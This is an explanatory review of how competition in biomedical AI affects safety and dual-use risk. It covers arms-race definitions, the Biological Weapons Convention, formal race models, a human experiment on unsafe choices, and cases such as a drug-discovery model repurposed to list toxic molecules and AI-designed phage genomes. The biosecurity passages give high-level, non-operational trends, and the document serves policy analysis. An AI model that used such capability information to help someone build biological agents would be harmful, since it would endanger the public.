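# Arms-Race Dynamics in Biomedical AI: How Competition Drives Dual-Use Capabilities, and What Might Restrain It

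## Dual use, arms races and AI in biology

Biomedical AI is the use of artificial intelligence in biology and medicine, for tasks such as finding drug candidates, designing vaccines and interpreting genomes. Companies, universities and governments compete to build systems for these tasks. Much of what makes a system useful for them, such as detailed knowledge of viruses or skill at planning experiments, could also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Competition therefore affects both the benefits and the dangers. People who study this competition borrow terms from biology, economics and international relations, sometimes loosely.

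### Two kinds of system

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. One model can draft a contract, write software and explain an immunology paper because its developers trained it on text from nearly every field. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to work through a task over many steps. In a podcast from RAND (2026), an American policy-research organisation, the biologist Steph Guerra describes "AI co-scientists", agents that help plan and carry out laboratory work.

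The medical uses of a frontier model can be routine. Public archives hold the genetic sequences of many viruses but often lack the treatment histories of the patients who carried them. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, can help find the published study behind a set of sequences and extract the relevant data. Researchers could then build databases that link viral genomes to the treatments patients received.

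A biological design tool is a specialised AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures that proteins and other biological molecules form when they bind to one another. A chemist looking for a drug against a particular protein can use it to judge which candidate molecules are likely to bind, and test only those in the laboratory. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its university partners, works on DNA sequences at the scale of whole genomes.

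The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 experts. Several participants thought that general-purpose models lower the barriers for a wide range of users, including malicious ones. Others were more concerned that biological design tools expand what sophisticated users can attempt. Such an effect is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Participants also pointed out that users can chain tools together into automated workflows, so testing any single model may miss what the combination can do.

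### Dual use

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In export control the term usually means "civilian and military", but biologists use it more broadly because civilians can also do harm with microbes. Guerra gives the example of a model that reasons well about complex biological systems. That ability supports research, diagnosis and teaching, but it could also give a hostile user harmful insights.

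The Belfer Center describes AI in biology as a stack of three layers: the models, the biological data, and the manufacturing equipment that turns a digital design into a physical product. Each layer is useful by itself, and the Center attributes the risk to their combination. It would therefore be a mistake to look for the dual-use part of a system and remove it.

Developers limit misuse of their models with safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and user vetting. Dual use makes these safeguards difficult to set, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may type the same question. Some developers therefore offer trusted access, giving vetted users capabilities that they withhold from the public. Governments can add pre-release review, in which a government or other outside body tests a model before the public can use it. All of these measures are harder to apply to open-weight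 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

### The competitors and their prizes

AI companies compete mainly for revenue and market share. Biology is one of their many markets, though public success in it is attractive.

Biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms want AI to reverse a long decline in research productivity. According to the Belfer Center, the number of approved drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2012. That compounds to about a hundredfold fall. A firm whose models pick better drug candidates could avoid years of failed experiments, and patients with cancer or Alzheimer's disease would benefit too. Academic groups compete more for priority and prestige than for sales, which gives them a reason to publish quickly and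 in detail.

Governments have wider aims. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan described the United States as racing for global dominance in AI and named both economic and military benefits (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). The Belfer Center also wants the United States to keep its lead over China in AI and biotechnology, but warns that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. China's aims are harder to establish from American accounts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though its companies compete hard on models already in use.

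The United Kingdom has a stake in both the industry and defence against outbreaks. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy set out plans to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. Prestige matters to states as it does to scientists. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites work on the American–Soviet space race that found prestige helped drive technological competition.

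### What counts as an arms race

Part of what politicians and journalists often call an arms race is better described as an innovation race, a competition to reach a discovery or product first for profit, prestige or advantage, such as two firms pursuing the same cancer drug. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, describes most AI competition this way. It argues that profit drives the competition, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. Commercial and military work are less separate than this suggests, since Arbel and Tokson report that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the integration of AI into a variety of military systems.

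In an arms race, rivals build up military capability in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with warships before the First World War and the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies a strict test from the scholar Michael D. Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race by "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more nations. The growth must result from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 percent.

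The United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capability and policy, but not the one on spending, at least on the American figures. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Department of Defense put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. A programme that small can grow very fast, but even doubling it in a single year would have raised the department's total spending by less than one percent, far below Wallace's threshold. The estimate is crude because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the department's budget and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", a contest over whose organisations can put the technology to use.

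A security dilemma arises when a state's defensive steps look threatening to a rival, whose response then makes both less secure. This can happen without a surge in spending. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. As Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, summarises the argument, states with basically compatible goals can still end up in competition and even at war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of Germany in the First World War, which developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage. Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it can deter an attack, but the rival's reaction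 can leave both states less secure.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and found that scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. They also tend to agree that this competition could include an arms race in military applications. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argues that even military AI did not qualify as an arms race in 2021, and prefers the term "security dilemma". Its figures are now several years old, so they cannot settle whether military AI qualifies today.

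Some researchers still use the phrase "arms race". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes a military AI arms race from a corporate AI race and compares both to the Cold War, in that taking part may serve each competitor's short-term interest but leave everyone worse off. Rendall and colleagues think the prospect of superintelligence could set off a real arms race, because the first state to develop it might be able to dominate the others. If they are right, the objection that AI is "general-purpose" is much weaker, because general capability would itself be the decisive military asset.

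Arbel and Tokson doubt that any such lead would last. They argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. That gap is an example of follower lag, the time between a leader reaching a capability and others making an equivalent available. Who is right depends on whether AI could improve itself fast enough for a leader to pull away before others catch up, and nobody has shown whether it could.

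*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI firms invoke a race with China to keep regulation light. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Arbel and Tokson add that such talk can create the rivalry it describes, because each side reads the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. The rivalry may still be real, but these arguments are a reason to ask for evidence of what competitors actually do. Formal models of races help identify which behaviour to look for.

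In biology, the label affects the choice of remedy. Rules that bind every firm in a market can slow an innovation race without putting any of them at a disadvantage. A security dilemma between states eases when each can see that the other's programme is defensive, but this is hard to establish in biology because vaccine and weapons work may need the same microbes and equipment. An "arms race" in the strict sense would involve states building up biological weapons against each other, which international law forbids.

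### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the treaty by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 states parties. They undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or to help anyone else obtain them. They must also prohibit these activities within their territory, which extends the ban to companies and private individuals.

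The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose. Article I, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" when a state holds them in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. An agent designed with AI therefore falls under the treaty without any amendment. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine does not break the treaty. Article X gives states a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, so the treaty also protects trade in dual-use biology.

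The Convention has no verification body and, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, no independent inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France each hold a veto there. A working group with compliance and verification on its agenda must report to a review conference in 2027. After its August session the group had five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and delegations still disagreed sharply about controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology.

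### From a design to a physical product

A digital design can't cure or infect anyone until someone makes it and tests it in a laboratory. For medicines this stage is long, because a promising molecule still has to go through animal studies and clinical trials. The Belfer Center stresses that a model's prediction remains uncertain until those results are in. An attacker would have no regulator to satisfy, but would still need equipment, materials and laboratory skill, much of which is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by practice and cannot easily write it down.

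The Belfer Center judges that these physical barriers still matter but are weakening. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable warned against overconfidence in either direction, since an impressive answer from a model is not a working capability and today's bottlenecks may not last. One remaining check is synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA and RNA examine orders and customers' identities.

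Competition can speed up both the design and the laboratory work, for people developing treatments and for anyone who would misuse the same tools. It can also speed up protection, since firms and states can race to build vaccines, diagnostic tests and better screening. A faster pace could therefore leave the world safer or less safe, depending on whether protection arrives before the dangerous capabilities it guards against.

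## How a race changes the choice between speed and safety

A developer in a race can spend its time and money making a system more capable or making it safe, but time spent on safety may let a rival finish first. Game-theory models, which describe mathematically how people choose when their results depend on what others choose, can show how far a developer would cut safety under given assumptions about the prize, the danger and the rivals. Most of these models concern very powerful AI or military technology, so their results need checking against conditions in biomedicine.

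### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, based on its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in a disaster that ruins every team, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing disaster.

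A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", a measure of how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity does not require hostility. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it came second has a high e, while a large firm that could license the winner's product has a low one.

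Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader's payoff from winning is s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without losing. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which would give it a payoff of about s − D. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, the value it places on the leader's success multiplied by the chance of that success. Overtaking pays when

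s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to D/e before the runner-up has a reason to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the result is

safety = min(1, D/e).

With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its safety to 0.2, and it would gain nothing because it already gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind. If the leader tried a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could win with just under 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 it would get from losing.

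With e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The runner-up now gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will take any chance of winning safely. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting safety to the point where the runner-up would have to abandon all precautions to draw level. If e were 0.2 or less, the leader could maintain complete safety with the same lead.

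These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The more capable team wins in every case, as it would have if every team had been careful, so the race adds danger without changing who wins. The percentages depend on the arbitrary assumption that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit, so they are not forecasts.

When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Lowering e to 0.5 reduces the two-team figure to 42 percent.

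### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even their own. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Skill matters more than cutting corners when the range of capabilities is wide, and cutting corners matters more when it is narrow.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 2, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 0.5, e = 0.5 |
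|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind also can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety most. When everyone's capability is public, the danger is greatest if the top two teams are close. Which of these two situations is more dangerous depends on the range of skill among the teams and the enmity between them.

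*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the basic model. Instead of guaranteeing a win, the highest score only improves a state's chances. "Decisiveness" is the paper's term for how strongly scores determine the winner. When decisiveness is low, a state that is behind may still win through a lucky discovery. As decisiveness rises without limit, the leader's safety approaches its value in the basic model, min(1, D/e).

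Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. If two states learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful without much risk of being overtaken, and the laggard has little reason to gamble. If they learn that they are close, they may cut safety sharply to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety gives little advantage even in a close race, and close rivals stop making such cuts.

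The history of the atomic bomb gives some idea of what decisiveness means in practice. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and scientists in several countries went on publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased spending and pressed on despite safety concerns.

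Mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, and it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. Other explanations, such as wartime urgency, could account for the same behaviour.

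When several laboratories handle dangerous material or several companies release similar models, the loser of a race can cause a disaster too. The basic model also assumes that only the winner can, so Emery-Xu and colleagues considered races in which the loser's precautions matter as well. Each state then bears all of the delay from its own caution but controls only part of the risk, so it chooses to be less careful. If neither state knows any capabilities, e is 1, and both contribute equally to the risk, the level of safety can fall by half.

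### When a laggard deploys early

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, found that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one, whereas in the basic model close races are more dangerous. In the paper's model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait, deploy a version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

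A laggard that is far behind waits, because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. A laggard that would not much mind losing also waits. The dangerous laggard is fairly capable and has high enmity, meaning it would mind losing a great deal. It can still win, but probably only by deploying the technology before understanding it, and it may push the leader into taking more risk as well. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. If this laggard catches up, the shared risk falls, because it no longer needs to gamble to win.

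The difference from the basic model comes from timing. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once, and the leader can always lower its safety enough to stay ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state can wait for more knowledge, so a competitor that is level with its rival has something to lose by rushing.

They also found that better safety techniques can increase the total risk. A state that would have deployed a modest version of a technology may switch to a more powerful one because that version has become somewhat safer. Similarly, a company with improved filters could release a biology model that it would otherwise have held back. This effect, called risk compensation, disappears once a technology is safe enough. It is also weaker when enmity is high, since states are then more likely to have already deployed the riskier versions.

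The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the choice to racing or pausing and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival. Two states that are nearly level both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very severe, in which case each prefers to pause whatever the other does. At intermediate severity, the result can depend on trust, with both states willing to pause if each expects the other to. The leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Restraint by the leader alone is therefore weakest when the laggard has a real chance of winning.

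### Fragmentation, hidden progress and the pull of the prize

Several economists published models in 2026 that treat racing as a problem of market structure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. If the same total resources are spread over a more fragmented industry, more of them go to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers can help in some versions of the model, though they can also raise prices and reduce the variety of research.

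*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, they keep pace with safety knowledge because neither wants to destroy its own business. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. Patience and faster progress on safety also favour restraint.

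Restraint is harder when companies can hide their capabilities, and AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can conceal its progress until deployment has time to build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding with that rival.

This is compatible with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because the two results involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn who is ahead and then make a single choice. Firms that observe each other continuously can slow down when a rival does and speed up if the rival stops cooperating, which gives each firm a reason to keep cooperating.

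*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing but cannot start again, where the disaster is a collapse of the whole industry. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, it is possible that neither ever stops. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm may wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. A firm that suspects its rival would never stop also has little reason to stop first.

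*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the incentive to race into parts: a laboratory values earlier income more than later income (discounting), bears only some of the danger its speed creates, and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving early. In Gan's main example, three competing laboratories pass through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power each may use for research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent.

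Removing the contest for the prize would close more than 90 percent of the gap between those two risks. This figure is less informative than it looks because it depends on how the inputs were chosen. The 18-month duration and the 75 percent risk come from another group's scenario, and Gan made the contest strong enough that laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The contest's share of the gap also depends on the order of the calculation. Averaged over both possible orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the initial risk is 25 percent.

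The comparison between one careful laboratory and a common rule does not depend on that split. When a single laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the competitive pressure remains. Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 to leave the race's speed unchanged because it sets no limit on speed.

### An experiment with human players

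In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recorded how people chose in a simple race, whereas formal models rely on assumptions about those choices. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps.

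Each round also paid a small amount in an experimental currency:

| A player's own choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. After the first five, it had a 20 percent chance of ending with each round, so players could not know which round was the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. Throughout, players could see both sides' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and previous choices.

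Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback that would wipe out everything a player had earned, but only players who won or tied faced it. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds would face a 40 percent risk.

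The rules rewarded taking a small risk. Over nine rounds, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. But if both players always chose Unsafe, they would expect only 6.8 each at the 90 percent maximum, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. At the 10 percent maximum, they would expect about 61 each, so constant risk-taking did not harm the pair in that group.

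The data did not support the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group later to look for a larger contrast.

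The researchers then explored what else might explain the choices, using regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor. In the fullest analysis, when a participant was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this association was weaker in the fullest analysis.

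The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when first-round choices were left out of the analysis (p = 0.113). After a participant had chosen Unsafe, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed.

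Since the researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The patterns are also associations, and the regressions do not isolate the effect of one move on the next, because a player's choice and the opponent's last move both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han also could not compare people who were racing with people developing the same technology alone, because every participant had a rival and only the maximum risk varied. The players risked only their own earnings, whereas a biological accident could harm people who never chose to take part.

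To interpret the results, they built a computer model in which strategies that earn more become more common. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. The model matched the human data best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it explains the broad pattern but not individual decisions.

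In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models and added races with up to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still make errors in tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic or relabeling the two actions could change a model's later choices, even though the game was the same.

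The models did not share a common strategy. Some played Unsafe at similar overall rates but responded differently to opponents and to their position in the race. Adding players had no consistent effect. The follow-up therefore does not confirm the human pattern. A change of wording can change the result, which is a reason for caution about simulations that use language models in place of companies or people.

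### How well the models fit biomedicine

In the basic model, delay does no harm, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety, however long that took. In medicine, however, people die while they wait. Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year and extra safety work would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to 5,000 deaths. The work would still be worthwhile if it removed a 1 percent chance of an outbreak that would kill a million people, since that would save an expected 10,000 lives. If it removed only a 0.1 percent chance, it would save an expected 1,000 lives, fewer than the 5,000 lost to the delay. A race can make firms too hasty, but the speed they would choose without rivals is not necessarily the right one.

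Gan accounts for delay with a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, but the comparison between racing and a common rule includes only the laboratories' own gains and losses. It leaves out patients who would benefit from earlier treatments and members of the public whom a catastrophe would harm. These omissions push the answer in opposite directions, so the 69-month figure should not be read as an ideal pace for medical research.

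Competitors in biomedicine often share the prize. Several companies can sell different drugs for the same disease, and a small firm that discovers a molecule may license it to a larger one for royalties. A runner-up that expects to earn something has a lower e, which lets the leader choose a higher level of safety. Scientific credit is harder to divide, so academic groups may compete more fiercely even when less money is at stake.

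Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out what deliberate sharing would do in the basic model. Firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the firms in the earlier example (D = 0.2, e = 1) pledge half the prize and value each donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar kept, the winner's success is worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser. The effective enmity falls to 0.625, and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues suggest that the promise should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone. Their calculation concerns transformative AI and does not show that royalties or licences have made any biology company more careful.

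A safety failure can also destroy a firm's own market. Regulators can withdraw a drug that injures patients, patients can sue, and doctors may stop trusting the company. In the basic model, however, a disaster ruins everyone equally. Suppose a failure ruins only the firm responsible, and the runner-up then picks up business worth half the original prize. The runner-up now has more reason to stay behind a reckless leader. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, it overtakes only if s − 0.2 > 0.5(1 − s), so the leader can raise its safety to about 0.47, instead of 0.2, without being overtaken.

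This protection works best for harms that people can trace to a product. If someone misused a biology model, investigators might never learn which model was involved, and most of the victims would not be its customers. The developer would then bear only a small part of the damage. But a misuse that became public could lead governments to restrict the whole industry, an outcome similar to the collapse in *Racing to Ruin*. Firms that take this possibility seriously share an interest in restraint, provided they can see whether their rivals are also being careful.

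Luck also matters, because a promising drug candidate can fail in clinical trials for unforeseen reasons. A small lead in the laboratory therefore does not guarantee a product, which makes drug development less decisive, in the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and weakens the reward for cutting corners. A contest to release the most capable model may be more decisive, because buyers can compare test scores on the day of release. The same company could therefore face strong pressure to cut corners on its models but only moderate pressure in its drug programme.

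### When competition improves safety

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that found an inverted-U relationship: innovation rises with competition up to a point, then falls. A firm with no serious rivals can keep profiting from its existing products without improving them. Some competition gives it a reason to improve them, but very intense competition can leave so little profit that a firm far behind has no reason to invest.

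The finding is about innovation, so it does not show how much competition would be best for safety. A market at the top of the curve might produce many new treatments and also many careless releases. The finding does suggest that the effect of adding competition depends on how much there already is. Breaking up a complacent monopoly could have quite different effects from adding a tenth firm to a desperate race.

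Competition is most likely to improve safety when customers can see how safe a product is and are willing to pay for safety. A hospital buying diagnostic software cares whether it misses tumours, so a vendor with better evidence that its product detects them can win the contract. Careful testing then helps the vendor compete, contrary to the basic assumption that safety only slows a team down. Rivals also have a reason to find and publicise each other's mistakes.

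The same process is less reliable at preventing misuse. A drug company can check whether a design tool accurately predicts how molecules bind, because accuracy affects its own results, but it can't easily check whether the tool would help a stranger cause an outbreak. Even if it could, most of the benefit of a better safeguard would go to people other than the buyer and seller, and a customer may prefer a competitor's less restricted model if the safeguard blocks legitimate work.

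## Why a system that helps find cures can also help cause harm

Drug companies buy design tools for their accurate predictions. A chemist who wants a safe medicine can use a toxicity model to discard molecules that are likely to be poisonous, but someone who wants a poison could use the same model to find them. A developer who makes the model more accurate for drug companies therefore also makes it more accurate for people who want to cause harm.

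*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the example of protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used them to speed up work on vaccines and to predict how well the virus would escape the immune system, which an attacker could also want to know.

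### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to Chan and colleagues, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, some known agents and others new.

The list consisted of predictions. Urbina and colleagues did not make or test any of the molecules, so they did not show how many would have been toxic or how many a chemist could have produced. They were specialists in drug discovery, so they also did not show that a beginner could have done the same. The molecules were chemicals, which can't reproduce or spread from one person to another. Still, once the model existed, changing its purpose took alarmingly little extra work.

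Living agents are harder to design. Chan and colleagues distinguish six achievements: predicting what a protein does, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, getting a viable organism from it, and giving that organism hazardous properties. Success at one does not imply success at the next. A new sequence is not necessarily dangerous either, because an agent that could cause large-scale harm would probably need several traits at once, including the ability to spread.

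The earlier steps have become much cheaper, though. A bioengineer writes in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, that about one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. At those rates, a team that wanted ten working proteins would have had to test about 10,000 designs in 2022 but only about 20 in 2025, which a small laboratory can afford.

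The same writer describes a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the outer coat of a harmless virus so it could carry DNA into the brain. The company reports that the virus reached 94 percent of neurons in mice, which could help in treating conditions such as Huntington's disease. The company had removed the genes the virus needs to copy itself, so the experiment was safe. But someone could also try to change which organs a dangerous virus can reach.

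### Bacteriophage genomes designed with AI

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, were the first to use AI to design complete phage genomes. They used versions of the genome language models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write new genomes modelled on that of ΦX174, a small phage that infects *E. coli*.

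Writing a genome is harder than designing a protein. As Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* explains, a protein is a self-contained chain, whereas even the simplest genome has several genes and control elements that must work together. A single mutation is often enough to disable the genome.

The researchers built nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 working phages, a success rate of about 5 percent, according to CAS, a chemical information service. Some of the 16 infected *E. coli* as well as natural ΦX174 or better. King and colleagues confirmed by electron microscopy that the shell of one contained a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the usual one. But the War on the Rocks article notes that every design that worked was at least 92 percent identical to an existing virus.

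None of these phages can infect a person. A phage attaches to a bacterium using a protein that recognises particular structures on the bacterium's surface. *Artificial Intelligence in Bacteriophage Science*, a review, describes this protein as governing which hosts a phage can infect. Human cells lack those surface structures, and they would not copy a phage even if its DNA got inside, because its genes depend on bacterial machinery.

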